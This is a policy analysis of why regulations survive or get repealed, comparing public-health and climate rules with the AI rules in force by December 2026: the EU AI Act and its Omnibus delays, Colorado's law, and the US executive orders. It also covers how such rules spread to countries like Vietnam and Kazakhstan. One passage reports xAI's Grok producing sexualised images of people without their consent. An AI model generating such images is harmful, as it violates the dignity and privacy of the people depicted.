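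### Denmark's fat tax and Australia's carbon price

In October 2011, Denmark became the first country to tax saturated fat when it introduced a tax of 16 kroner (about €2) per kilogram. The tax had almost unanimous support in parliament, according to *The Proof of the Pudding*, a critical study from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank. The government had adopted it mainly to raise money, as part of a package that cut income tax, and lost power in an election a few weeks before the tax began.

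Denmark repealed its fat tax after fifteen months. The tax ministry said the tax had raised prices, increased companies' administrative costs, put jobs at risk and, to a lesser extent, led Danes to shop across the border, according to Medical Xpress' *Denmark to scrap world's first fat tax* (2012). Bødker, Pisinger and colleagues, in *The rise and fall of the world's first fat tax*, describe food companies threatening lawsuits and casting doubt on the evidence. Hardly anyone defended the tax, and politicians barely mentioned health when they repealed it.

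*Denmark admits its fat tax failure*, from the Adam Smith Institute, cites a poll in which 70% of Danes called the tax bad or very bad and 80% said it hadn't changed what they ate. The institute opposes such taxes and doesn't name the pollster. Researchers later found that saturated fat intake had fallen by 4%, according to the campaign group Sustain's *Danish 'fat tax' saved lives*. Like Stockholm's drivers, Danes had changed their behaviour without noticing. Danes trust their institutions and pay high taxes, so anyone forecasting from national attitudes would have expected the tax to survive.

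Australian Prime Minister Julia Gillard promised before the 2010 election that there would be no carbon tax, but then needed the Greens' support to stay in office. From July 2012, a few hundred large emitters had to pay A$23 for each tonne of carbon dioxide. In a 2012 Lowy Institute poll, 63% of respondents opposed the law. The opposition leader, Tony Abbott, campaigned to "axe the tax" and won the 2013 election, and his government repealed the law in July 2014.

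Australia's carbon tax applied to companies, but voters saw it as a charge on themselves. The Treasury had expected household electricity bills to rise by about 10%. The government compensated most households with tax cuts and higher benefits, and Tony Abbott kept most of these when he repealed the tax, so the people who had gained from them had little reason to defend a tax they disliked. Because Abbott had pledged repeal before the tax began, a power company considering a cleaner plant had good reason to wait for the election result.

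Australia's tolerance for compulsion can't explain the repeal of its carbon price. The country has had compulsory voting since 1924 and was the first to make seat belts compulsory. In December 2012, five months after the carbon price began, the same government made tobacco companies sell cigarettes in plain packs. Both main parties backed the rule, and it survived Abbott's victory. Support among smokers rose from about 28% to 49% after the packs went on sale, according to the International Tobacco Control survey.

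### What separates the survivors

The table compares these cases, leaving out seat belts because each American state had its own politics.

| Rule | Parties when it was adopted | Did opponents of the rule later win power? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm congestion charge | nearly all against | yes, 2006 | kept, later raised |
| Gothenburg congestion charge | broad coalition in favour | no | kept |
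| Austrian vaccine mandate | broad majority in favour | no | repealed after 5 months |
| Danish fat tax | nearly all in favour | no | repealed after 15 months |
| Australian carbon price | split | yes, 2013 | repealed after 2 years |
| Australian plain packs | both main parties in favour | no | kept |

Six hand-picked cases can't establish a general rule, but they are enough to cast doubt on a few assumptions. Cross-party backing at the time of the vote didn't save the Austrian or Danish rules. A hostile new government is a threat to a rule, as it also was to New Zealand's tobacco law, but Stockholm's charge survived one and the Austrian mandate fell without one.

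It seems to matter more whether anyone powerful would lose something if the rule were repealed. In Stockholm, former opponents of the congestion charge soon had a use for the money. The national government and the region agreed on a road package worth around €10 billion and earmarked the revenue from the charge for a new bypass. Börjesson thinks this deal explains why every established party came to support the charge. Denmark's fat tax also raised money, but the revenue went into the general budget, where no particular group would miss it.

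Who pays for a rule affects its survival less than one might expect. Residents of Stockholm's inner city paid more in congestion charges than people outside it and saved less travel time, yet the city voted to keep the charge. A rule is less likely to last when people keep noticing its cost but can't see its benefit. For example, people regularly see higher food and electricity bills, but they can't see healthier arteries or a slightly cooler planet.

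### From drivers and patients to a few AI companies

Most of the gains in public support in Stockholm and with seat belts came from millions of people living with the rule. Voters would have no similar experience of a testing duty for frontier models. If the duty works, voters won't see what it prevented, and opponents can say that nothing would have happened anyway. Supporters shouldn't count on public opinion warming to the duty after adoption, though it is also unlikely to annoy people the way a fine for skipping a vaccine does.

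The resistance that Schmelz and Bowles measured mostly doesn't carry over to companies either. A company with a legal department weighs the penalty against the cost of complying, and resentment over lost autonomy matters little. Something similar could still happen on a small scale, because developers currently share some information with government testers voluntarily. Once the law specifies what they must hand over, their lawyers may advise them to share nothing more.

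Patashnik's point about investment applies best to AI. A developer that has hired an evaluation team and rebuilt its release process around a legal duty has a reason to want its competitors bound too. Car makers split this way in 2019, when Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California on stricter emission limits than the Trump administration wanted, while General Motors and Toyota sided with the administration. But companies invest only if they expect the rule to last, and postponing a deadline, as the EU did with the AI Act's high-risk duties, penalises those that prepared on time.

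A rule can also create a group whose income depends on it. Every firm on California's planned registry of AI auditors would have something to lose if the state dropped outside checks. Their support could partly make up for the main political weakness of rules on a handful of companies: the companies have much at stake and can organise easily, while the people protected are spread across the whole population. Denmark's food industry had the same advantage against a rule with hardly any organised defenders.

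The carbon price shows how a rule that binds a few hundred firms can end up affecting everyone. Testing a frontier model costs little compared with training it, so a testing requirement should barely affect prices. Blocking or withdrawing a model that people use every day would affect them directly, and the company would make sure they knew the government was responsible. Powers to block or withdraw models are therefore less likely to last than testing requirements, even though both bind only the developer.

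Austria's mandate was designed for one variant of the virus and took effect during another. AI laws that use training compute to decide which models they cover run a similar risk, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less compute. If the threshold missed dangerous models and caught harmless ones, the law's defenders, like Rauch, would have no good argument for enforcing it. Legislators can reduce this risk by letting a regulator update the threshold, as the AI Act does.

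## How have AI rules held up so far?

In only a few years, several governments have changed their minds about AI rules. The table shows how some of the main rules stood on 5 December 2026, along with a Canadian bill that never became law.

| Rule | Adopted | Original start | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's measures on generative AI | July 2023 | August 2023 | in force |
| US executive order on AI | October 2023 | first reports due January 2024 | revoked January 2025 |
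| Colorado AI Act | May 2024 | February 2026 | postponed, then replaced before it applied |
| Canada's AI and Data Act | never (introduced June 2022) | none | lapsed January 2025 |
| EU bans on certain uses of AI | June 2024 | February 2025 | in force, with one ban added |
| EU duty to train staff in AI | June 2024 | February 2025 | weakened July 2026 |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | June 2024 | August 2025 | in force |
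| EU labels for chatbots and deepfakes | June 2024 | August 2026 | in force |
| EU machine-readable marks on AI content | June 2024 | August 2026 | postponed to December 2026 for older systems |
| EU high-risk duties, stand-alone systems | June 2024 | August 2026 | postponed to December 2027 |
| EU high-risk duties, AI inside products | June 2024 | August 2027 | postponed to August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | in force |

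Seven of the twelve were delayed, weakened or dropped, five of them before they had started to apply.

### The EU's Digital Omnibus

In July 2025 more than 40 heads of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models for two years. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. In September Mario Draghi, whose 2024 report on European competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda, called for a pause on the high-risk stage. On 19 November the Commission proposed one in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

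The European Commission blamed slow preparation. Governments were late in naming the authorities and testing bodies that would apply the Act, and the technical standards did not exist. The standards matter because the Act's duties are general. The Act requires the maker of a hiring tool to manage risks and use suitable data, and a standard sets out how an engineer can do this. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. Europe's standards bodies missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for finishing the standards.

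The Commission first wanted the duties to start once the standards were ready, and by December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. In March 2026 members of the Parliament asked for fixed dates, according to the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The compromise of 7 May, announced in the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), fixes the start dates at December 2027 and August 2028. So the duties will not start before December 2027, even if the standards are ready a year early. If the standards are late again, companies will have the same argument for another delay.

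Parliament approved the law in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament press release, *AI Act*). It took effect on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), six days before the duties on stand-alone systems would have begun.

Part of the delay's effect is permanent. The AI Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in 2027 may therefore avoid duties it would have faced under the old timetable.

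The amendment also eased some duties. The Act had required every company that provides or uses AI to ensure that its staff understood it well enough. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), companies now need only take measures to support their staff's learning, because the stricter duty burdened small firms. The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component, so fewer products count as high-risk, and no longer applies the Act directly to machinery. The Commission will write separate AI requirements for machines, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026).

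Few people seem to have been satisfied. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry called the wider EU deregulation drive too slow, while digital-rights groups said it went too far. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes mostly cosmetic and argues that Brussels only gave itself more time.

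Pollsters don't seem to have asked Europeans about the delay itself. In a Eurobarometer survey published in February 2025, 84% agreed that AI at work needs careful management to protect privacy and transparency. In a YouGov poll commissioned by a campaign group, between 73% and 87% of people in six EU countries opposed letting companies train AI on personal data without asking first (Palstra, 2026, *YouGov poll shows overwhelming majority of Europeans do not want Big Tech*). That poll concerned a separate proposal on data protection. Neither poll shows that people cared about the high-risk timetable, but there is no sign that they wanted it relaxed.

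### A new ban on nudification apps

Public anger did help add a ban on AI "nudifier" apps to the AI Act in 2026. Early that year xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of people without their consent, and Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) describes the ban as a response to the global outrage that followed. Parliament had asked for the ban in March, in the same amendments as the fixed dates.

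The ban covers realistic sexual or intimate images, video and audio of identifiable people without their consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks it by selling a system that is intended to make such material, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

On that day, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU, according to research for Green members of the Parliament described in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had drawn more than six million visits from the EU in October. The only one that seemed to have closed was governed by Estonian law. Violating the ban carries the Act's highest fines, and the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are keeping such tools from spreading.

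One day is too short to call the ban a failure. But a rule can remain fully in force and still do very little, and counting only repeals and delays would make it look like a success. New York City has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, and the law lets employers decide whether it covers them.

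### The EU rules that kept their dates

The Omnibus kept the Act's first bans and its duties on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the AI Office and national authorities began enforcing them on 2 August 2026. The transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes took effect on schedule the same day.

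Enforcement began only four months ago, so there has been little chance to see how these rules hold up when a regulator fines a large company and the company's government objects. Models released before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in the United States. It required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring, lending and housing, to assess their systems' impact every year and take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. They could not agree on a revision in 2025 and only delayed the start to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

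xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act, and the Justice Department backed the suit. Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026) reports that a federal court suspended enforcement in April 2026 without deciding whether the law was constitutional. On 14 May, Governor Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. It drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments but retains duties to notify people and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

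Bargaining over the new law has continued. In October the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for twelve more months (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general's department kept the start date but promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The privacy group EPIC and other consumer advocates asked for stronger rules. As of 20 November, the law was still due to begin on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

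The public had no obvious part in any of this. The 2025 survey of all 50 states found that in every state, including Colorado, more people feared too little federal regulation of AI than too much. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* explains that consumer advocates negotiated the replacement with companies worried about costs.

### A revoked order and a lapsed bill

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly, but never finalized it.

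Donald Trump promised to repeal the order during the 2024 campaign and revoked it on his first day in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. A later order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, calls Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry". Pew found five months before the revocation that 58% of American adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. Trump still won the election, mostly on other issues.

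Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was part of a larger bill on privacy. It would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue for the worst offences. Critics from industry and civil society complained that it left key terms to be defined in later regulations and that the government had consulted too few people. A committee was still studying the bill in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued, which ended all unfinished government bills.

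Trudeau's party won the next election under Mark Carney and could have reintroduced the bill, but the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the government would put less emphasis on regulation. In a Leger poll later that year, 85% of Canadians agreed that governments should regulate AI, though agree-or-disagree questions tend to exaggerate support.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025. In November, House Republican leaders considered adding a new version to the annual defence bill, according to Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. That effort also failed.

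On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. An order cannot itself cancel a state law, as EPIC has repeatedly argued, but the lawsuits and the threat to funding could make such laws less attractive to states. The White House also directly pressured Republican-led states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

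In Congress, supporters of overriding state AI laws began to offer federal rules in exchange. A House draft from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft in September combined an override with a duty of care for AI companies and federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A law like the Senate draft could weaken California's rules and still leave the country with stricter rules overall.

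None of this had become a statute by the end of November, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. Trahan now wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed.

In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. Gallup did not ask whether the states or the federal government should write the rules.

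### Why nobody can yet say how long AI rules last

Most AI rules are still in force, so all anyone knows about their lifetimes is that they will be longer than the rules' present age. Statisticians call such lifetimes censored. Averaging only the lifetimes of rules that governments have cut ignores the censored ones and makes AI rules look more fragile than they are.

Take seven rules and count the months from adoption until the first delay, weakening or repeal, or until December 2026 if there was none.

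| Rule | Months | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 14 | intact |
| US executive order | 15 | cut |
| Colorado AI Act | 15 | cut |
| EU high-risk duties | 25 | cut |
| EU first bans | 30 | intact |
| EU general-purpose duties | 30 | intact |
| China's generative AI measures | 41 | intact |

The three cut rules lasted 18 months on average, but that average excludes the four rules still intact. Averaging all seven gives 24 months, which is also too low because it treats the intact rules as if they had ended today.

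The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, counts each rule for as long as it has been observed. Six rules were observed for at least 15 months (SB 53 is newer), and four of them stayed intact past that point. Four rules were observed for at least 25 months, and three stayed intact past that point. So the estimated chance that a rule stays intact for more than 25 months is 4/6 × 3/4, or 50%. No cuts came after that, so the estimate stays at 50% up to 41 months, where the data end. The typical lifetime could be a little over two years or several decades.

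Under the stronger assumption that every rule faces the same constant risk of being cut, three cuts in 170 months of combined observation imply one cut every 57 months. This estimate is too imprecise to be useful, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19 months to about 23 years. Narrowing the range to a factor of two in either direction would take around eight cuts.

The choice of rows also matters. Three of the seven rules come from the EU AI Act and are hardly independent of each other. Treating the Act as one law, first cut after 25 months, reduces the 57 months to 37. South Korea's law could count as intact or as cut, because its fines are on hold during a grace period.

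### Which explanations fit the record

Public backlash explains none of the cuts. Available polls show no majority against any of these rules, and in polls that asked people to choose, more feared too little regulation than too much. In Australia, by contrast, voters rejected the carbon price in an election. Low public attention probably made the cuts easier, since politicians could change rules on high-risk systems without many voters noticing.

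American trade pressure may have made Brussels more receptive to deregulation in general, but it doesn't explain which rules the Omnibus delayed. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies, and in November the US commerce secretary linked relief on steel tariffs to softer digital rules. However, the delayed rules fall largely on European employers, banks and manufacturers. The Omnibus left in place the rules on general-purpose models, which mostly bind American developers, and gave the AI Office a larger role in supervising systems built on those models.

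Missing standards are a much better explanation. The bans needed no standards, and the Code of Practice for the general-purpose duties, though more than two months late, came out three weeks before those duties began. The high-risk duties had nothing comparable. But missing standards can't explain why the EU also relaxed the staff-training duty, which had applied for well over a year without any, and they had no visible role in Colorado, Canada or the White House.

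Companies lobbied against nearly every rule in the table outside China, including the ones that survived. In the July 2025 letter, companies asked for relief from both the high-risk and the general-purpose duties, but got it only for the high-risk duties. The comparison is imperfect because the letter arrived a month before the general-purpose duties began, too late to pass an amendment. Still, Colorado also weakened its original law, which, like the high-risk duties, covered employers, lenders and many other ordinary businesses. The general-purpose duties and SB 53 bind a few developers, and the bans prohibit things that few respectable companies want to do. Rules that cover many businesses seem easier to weaken, particularly before they start, when nobody has yet built a business around them.

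Biden's order is the exception, since it covered only a handful of developers and still disappeared. A change of government is enough to explain that, but it mattered less elsewhere. Colorado had the same governor and majority party throughout, and it delayed its law before the federal lawsuit. In Canada, the governing party stayed in power and chose not to revive its own bill. Ursula von der Leyen led the European Commission when it proposed both the AI Act and the Omnibus, although the 2024 elections had moved the Parliament to the right in between. The US House changes hands in January 2027, and the new majority may protect state laws, because House Democrats are rewriting the leading override bill so that stricter state rules would survive.

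## How do AI rules spread from one country to another?

Governments sometimes copy a rule while its authors are softening it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Three weeks later, Vietnam's legislature adopted its own version of those duties. Vietnam's law took effect in March 2026, so on paper its high-risk duties apply well before the EU's, which now start in December 2027.

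Policy diffusion is the process by which one government's adoption of a policy changes the chance that others adopt it. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction*, wanted to know why free markets and democracy had spread so widely in the late twentieth century, and they set out four mechanisms:

- Learning: officials see that a policy worked elsewhere and adopt it for that reason.
- Competition: officials fear losing business to places with looser rules, or expect to gain by matching their neighbours.
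- Emulation, or imitation: officials copy a government they admire, whatever the policy achieved there.
- Coercion: a stronger government changes the cost of refusing, for example through trade terms or conditions on loans.

Coercion can also stop a rule from spreading, which was the aim of Trump's 2025 tariff threats over digital rules.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) tests four ways policies spread (learning, economic competition, imitation and coercion) on antismoking rules in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. It compares learning to avoiding a hot stove after seeing someone get burned, and imitation to jumping off a garage roof because your older brother did.

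They measured each mechanism separately. For learning, they used the share of a state's population that already lived under the same rule, and for imitation, whether the nearest bigger city had adopted it. The table shows how much each factor multiplied a city's odds of adopting a rule in a given year, first on its own and then in a model with all the factors.

| Mechanism | Change | Alone | All together |
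|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 10 points more of the state's population covered | × 1.49 | × 1.38 |
| Imitation | nearest bigger city has the rule | about × 3 | × 1.58 |
| Competition | one standard deviation more people nearby without the rule | × 0.67 | × 0.74 |
| Coercion | state has its own similar law | × 0.74 | × 0.71 |
| Coercion | state forbids local rules | × 0.06 | × 0.06 |

If a city has a 2% chance of acting in a given year, the first figure raises that chance to about 3%. Imitation looks much weaker in the full model because much of what seemed to be copying the bigger neighbour was actually learning from cities across the state. The effect of imitation also fades faster. When the researchers measured all the influences two years earlier, its coefficient fell by almost half, while those for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter.

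### Copying or coincidence?

Governments can adopt similar rules without copying each other because they face the same problem at about the same time, just as people on a street all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain. Braun and Gilardi (2006) call this "spurious diffusion". For example, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, governments around the world soon had to think about chatbots.

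Researchers usually solve this by measuring local conditions and checking whether other governments' choices still matter after accounting for them. Shipan and Volden controlled for each city's size, income and education, the share of smokers in its state and whether the state grew tobacco, among other things. They also gave every year its own baseline to account for anything that affected the whole country at once, such as an alarming medical report. This worked because they had more than 30,000 observations. Only a handful of countries have general AI laws, so researchers have to look for more direct evidence, such as a borrowed template or an official who admits to using one.

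Public AI registers, in which governments list the AI systems they use, show why similar texts aren't enough. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to publish one, and Nantes, Lyon and several national governments followed. This looks like a clear case of diffusion. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) checked which of 23 kinds of information each register covered. It scored the similarity of each pair of registers by dividing the number of kinds both covered by the number at least one covered. If one register covers five kinds, another covers eight, and they share four, the score is 4/9, or 0.44.

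If governments had been copying the latest examples, registers adopted around the same time should resemble each other more. Pairs adopted within two years of each other had an average similarity score of 0.540, against 0.504 for other pairs. When Das and Guha repeatedly shuffled the adoption dates among the registers, they found a gap at least as large about 18% of the time, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The two most similar registers were Chile's and Colombia's, which suggests regional borrowing, but the next most similar pair was Mexico's and a European collection.

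Das and Guha caution that similarity alone cannot establish borrowing, since registers may look alike because there are only so many ways to describe an AI system. Comparing forms would also miss cases where a government copied the idea of a register but designed its own form. The study left out city registers, so it cannot show whether national governments followed Amsterdam and Helsinki.

### The two forms of the Brussels effect

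The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules abroad the "Brussels effect". In its de facto form, companies apply EU rules worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. In its de jure form, other governments copy the rules into their own law. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, spread in both ways. Apple and Google adopted its standards for their global services, and it influenced laws in California and Brazil.

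The de facto effect depends on a company's costs. Suppose a firm sells hiring software in the EU and elsewhere. Following EU rules everywhere would cost it an extra €3 million a year, and maintaining a separate EU version would cost €4 million. It will sell one version, and job applicants in Canada will get EU protections. If the separate version cost only €500,000, the firm would sell two versions, and the Canadian applicants would lose those protections.

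When companies comply with one country's strict AI rules, this can lead other governments to adopt them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a company already following the strictest rules has a reason to lobby for them elsewhere, because its rivals would then have to pay the same costs.

### The 2022 forecast and what happened

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) forecast that parts of the AI Act, then only a proposal, were likely to spread through both companies and governments. They expected companies to apply some of the rules for high-risk systems worldwide, particularly for medical devices and some software for managing workers. They thought governments that trade heavily with the EU were likely to copy its rules, and that China was more likely to do so than the United States.

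Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argued that the EU's AI Act would not spread abroad as the GDPR did. A social network is hard to split by country, but a company can easily put a different or differently adjusted AI model into a car or phone app for each market. Crum also thought the Act was hard to copy because it mostly prescribes procedures and leaves the standards for later. On this view, governments, including the EU, will borrow parts of each other's rules as they learn.

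The de facto forecast is mostly untested because the high-risk duties it concerned have not begun. The limited evidence tends to support Crum's view. In 2024 Apple delayed its AI features in the EU, and Meta withheld a model that could process images, both citing European rules. The rules mainly concerned competition and data protection, but these cases show that companies can keep a separate European product when they want to.

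Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, looked for traces of EU law in the privacy documents of 11 AI companies from five countries. They found that the GDPR's influence was widespread. Five companies, including China's DeepSeek, used its term "data controller". Only the French company Mistral referred explicitly to the AI Act.

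This is weaker evidence against a Brussels effect than it sounds. The documents run only to August 2025, when the Act's duties on general-purpose models began. A company that changed how it tests models would also have little reason to mention it in a privacy policy. Tao and colleagues also found companies replacing the names of specific laws with phrases such as "applicable laws", which would hide some of those laws' influence. Even the GDPR's effect was partly regional, since OpenAI publishes a separate privacy policy for Europe.

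Safety testing may be the part of the Act most likely to have a de facto effect outside Europe. A developer can switch off a feature for Europeans, but it can't test a model for Europe alone. If the AI Office makes a company find and fix a dangerous ability before release, users in Brazil benefit too. It would be hard to prove that the Act caused this, though, because the largest developers were already testing their models and California now requires them to publish safety plans.

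Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast about governments has been more accurate, but only partly correct. South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan have passed laws that resemble the EU's. China wrote its own rules for chatbots before the EU finished the AI Act. In the United States, Colorado adopted EU-style categories such as "high-risk" systems, then dropped most of the duties attached to them.

South Korea's AI rules seem to borrow from both the EU and the United States. Their high-impact category resembles the EU's high-risk category, but their compute threshold of 10^26 operations matches the one in Biden's 2023 executive order, not the EU's. Korean drafters could have chosen such a round number independently, so the match suggests but doesn't prove that they borrowed it from the United States.

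### What Vietnam took from the EU

Vietnam had a framework for AI before it copied the EU's. In June 2025 its legislature passed a law on the digital technology industry with a short chapter on AI. By late September the science ministry had published a draft of a separate AI law. On 10 December 429 of 434 deputies voted for it, according to VnExpress' *National Assembly passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The older chapter took effect on 1 January 2026 and was in force for 59 days before the new law repealed it on 1 March.

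In *Vietnam's first standalone AI Law*, Le and Do call the new law a clear case of the Brussels effect. The table compares the EU's 2024 text with the official translation in *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by VGP, the Vietnamese government's news service.

| Subject | EU AI Act | Vietnam's AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | Art. 5: eight practices, including manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people and social scoring | Art. 7: manipulation and exploiting vulnerable people, plus fake content that threatens national security or public order; no mention of social scoring |
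| High-risk systems | Art. 6: depends mainly on the area of use | Art. 9: depends on possible harm, including to national interests |
| Duties for high-risk systems | Arts. 9–15: risk management, data quality, records, human oversight and more | Art. 14: much the same, but companies need not explain source code or detailed algorithms |
| Checks before launch | Art. 43: mostly by the company itself | Art. 13: by an outside body for systems on a list the prime minister issues, otherwise by the company if it prefers |
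| Labels | Art. 50 | Art. 11: nearly identical |
| General-purpose models | Arts. 51–55: documentation, and testing for the most capable | no specific duties |
| Fines | Art. 99: up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | Art. 29: no amounts, left to the government |

The labelling articles are the best evidence of direct copying. Both laws require the provider to add machine-readable marks and the user to add visible labels to deepfakes, and both relax the labelling rules for works of art. Two governments might independently require labels, but they would be unlikely to divide the work in the same way and make the same exception.

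Vietnam's and the EU's checks before launch are also more alike than they may seem. Crum describes the EU's procedure as essentially self-certification, and the EU's AI Act requires an outside body only for certain systems. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's first standalone AI law*, however, presents Vietnam's self-assessment as a departure from a more uniform system of outside checks in the EU.

The September draft was closer still to the EU's law. According to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's draft AI law*, its tier of "unacceptable" systems included real-time biometric identification in public places without safeguards. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risks would have had to test the models and report incidents, and large companies could have faced fines based on global revenue. MLex's *Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms* describes a version that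 cut the duties on general-purpose models and dropped registration for foreign providers, with fines of up to 2% of global revenue. Hanoi Times' *Vietnam moves to ban harmful AI systems over safety risks* reports that the draft the science minister presented on 17 November still had the unacceptable tier. The final text has neither the tier nor the revenue-based fines.

Vietnam's law is stricter than the EU's in other ways. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the organisation using it must compensate the victim and can then seek repayment from the provider (Art. 29). The AI Act has no such rule. Vietnam also requires important applications in essential sectors to run on national AI infrastructure (Art. 16). Systems already in use must comply within 12 months, or 18 in health, education and finance (Art. 35), whereas the EU exempts most existing high-risk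 systems.

### Kazakhstan's law

Kazakhstan's AI law took effect in January 2026. Unicase's *Kazakhstan's First Artificial Intelligence Law to Take Effect on 18 January 2026*, a law firm's summary, shows that it kept more of the EU's bans than Vietnam did, including those on social scoring and on sorting people by sensitive traits such as religion or political beliefs. Its ban on emotion recognition applies everywhere, while the EU's covers only workplaces and schools. But unlike the EU's, it no longer applies once the person gives explicit consent, and an employee whose manager asks for consent may not feel free to refuse.

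Kazakhstan went further than the EU on labels, requiring them on any text, image, audio or video that AI creates or modifies. Users can refuse to deal with an AI system unless a law requires it. Companies must manage risks throughout a system's life, review their assessments at least once a year and switch off a system that threatens people's rights. As in Vietnam, the state will build a national platform with data and computing power.

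Crum predicted that other governments might copy the EU's outright bans but would be unlikely to copy its combination of two regimes, one for high-risk uses and one for general-purpose models. Vietnam's legislators adopted the high-risk regime but not the one for general-purpose models. But they also copied the procedural duties for high-risk systems, which Crum thought would not spread easily. Copying these duties does not ensure that they will be enforced, and *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) cites critics who doubt that EU-style rules suit countries with different norms, economies and capacity to enforce them.

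### Australia's age limit for social media

Australia's social media law is a test of how quickly a strict rule can spread. The law, passed in November 2024, requires social media companies to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Companies, but not children or parents, face fines of up to A$49.5 million. In a YouGov poll that month, 77% of Australians supported the limit. The law took effect on 10 December 2025, and within about five weeks companies had removed some 4.7 million accounts.

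Other governments moved to set their own age limits for social media before they could know whether Australia's worked. In November 2025, Denmark's government and most parties in parliament agreed on a minimum age of 15, though parents could allow accounts from 13. Malaysia's cabinet chose 16 the same month. In January 2026, France's National Assembly voted for a minimum age of 15, and in February Spain's prime minister announced a minimum of 16. Indonesia started applying its own limit of 16 to platforms it considers high-risk in late March, less than four months after Australia's took effect.

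Denmark and Malaysia, at least, could not have learned from Australia's results, because they acted before there were any. But officials may have learned that such a law was politically safe, because a government had passed one and voters liked it. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in September 2025 that she was watching Australia's policy closely.

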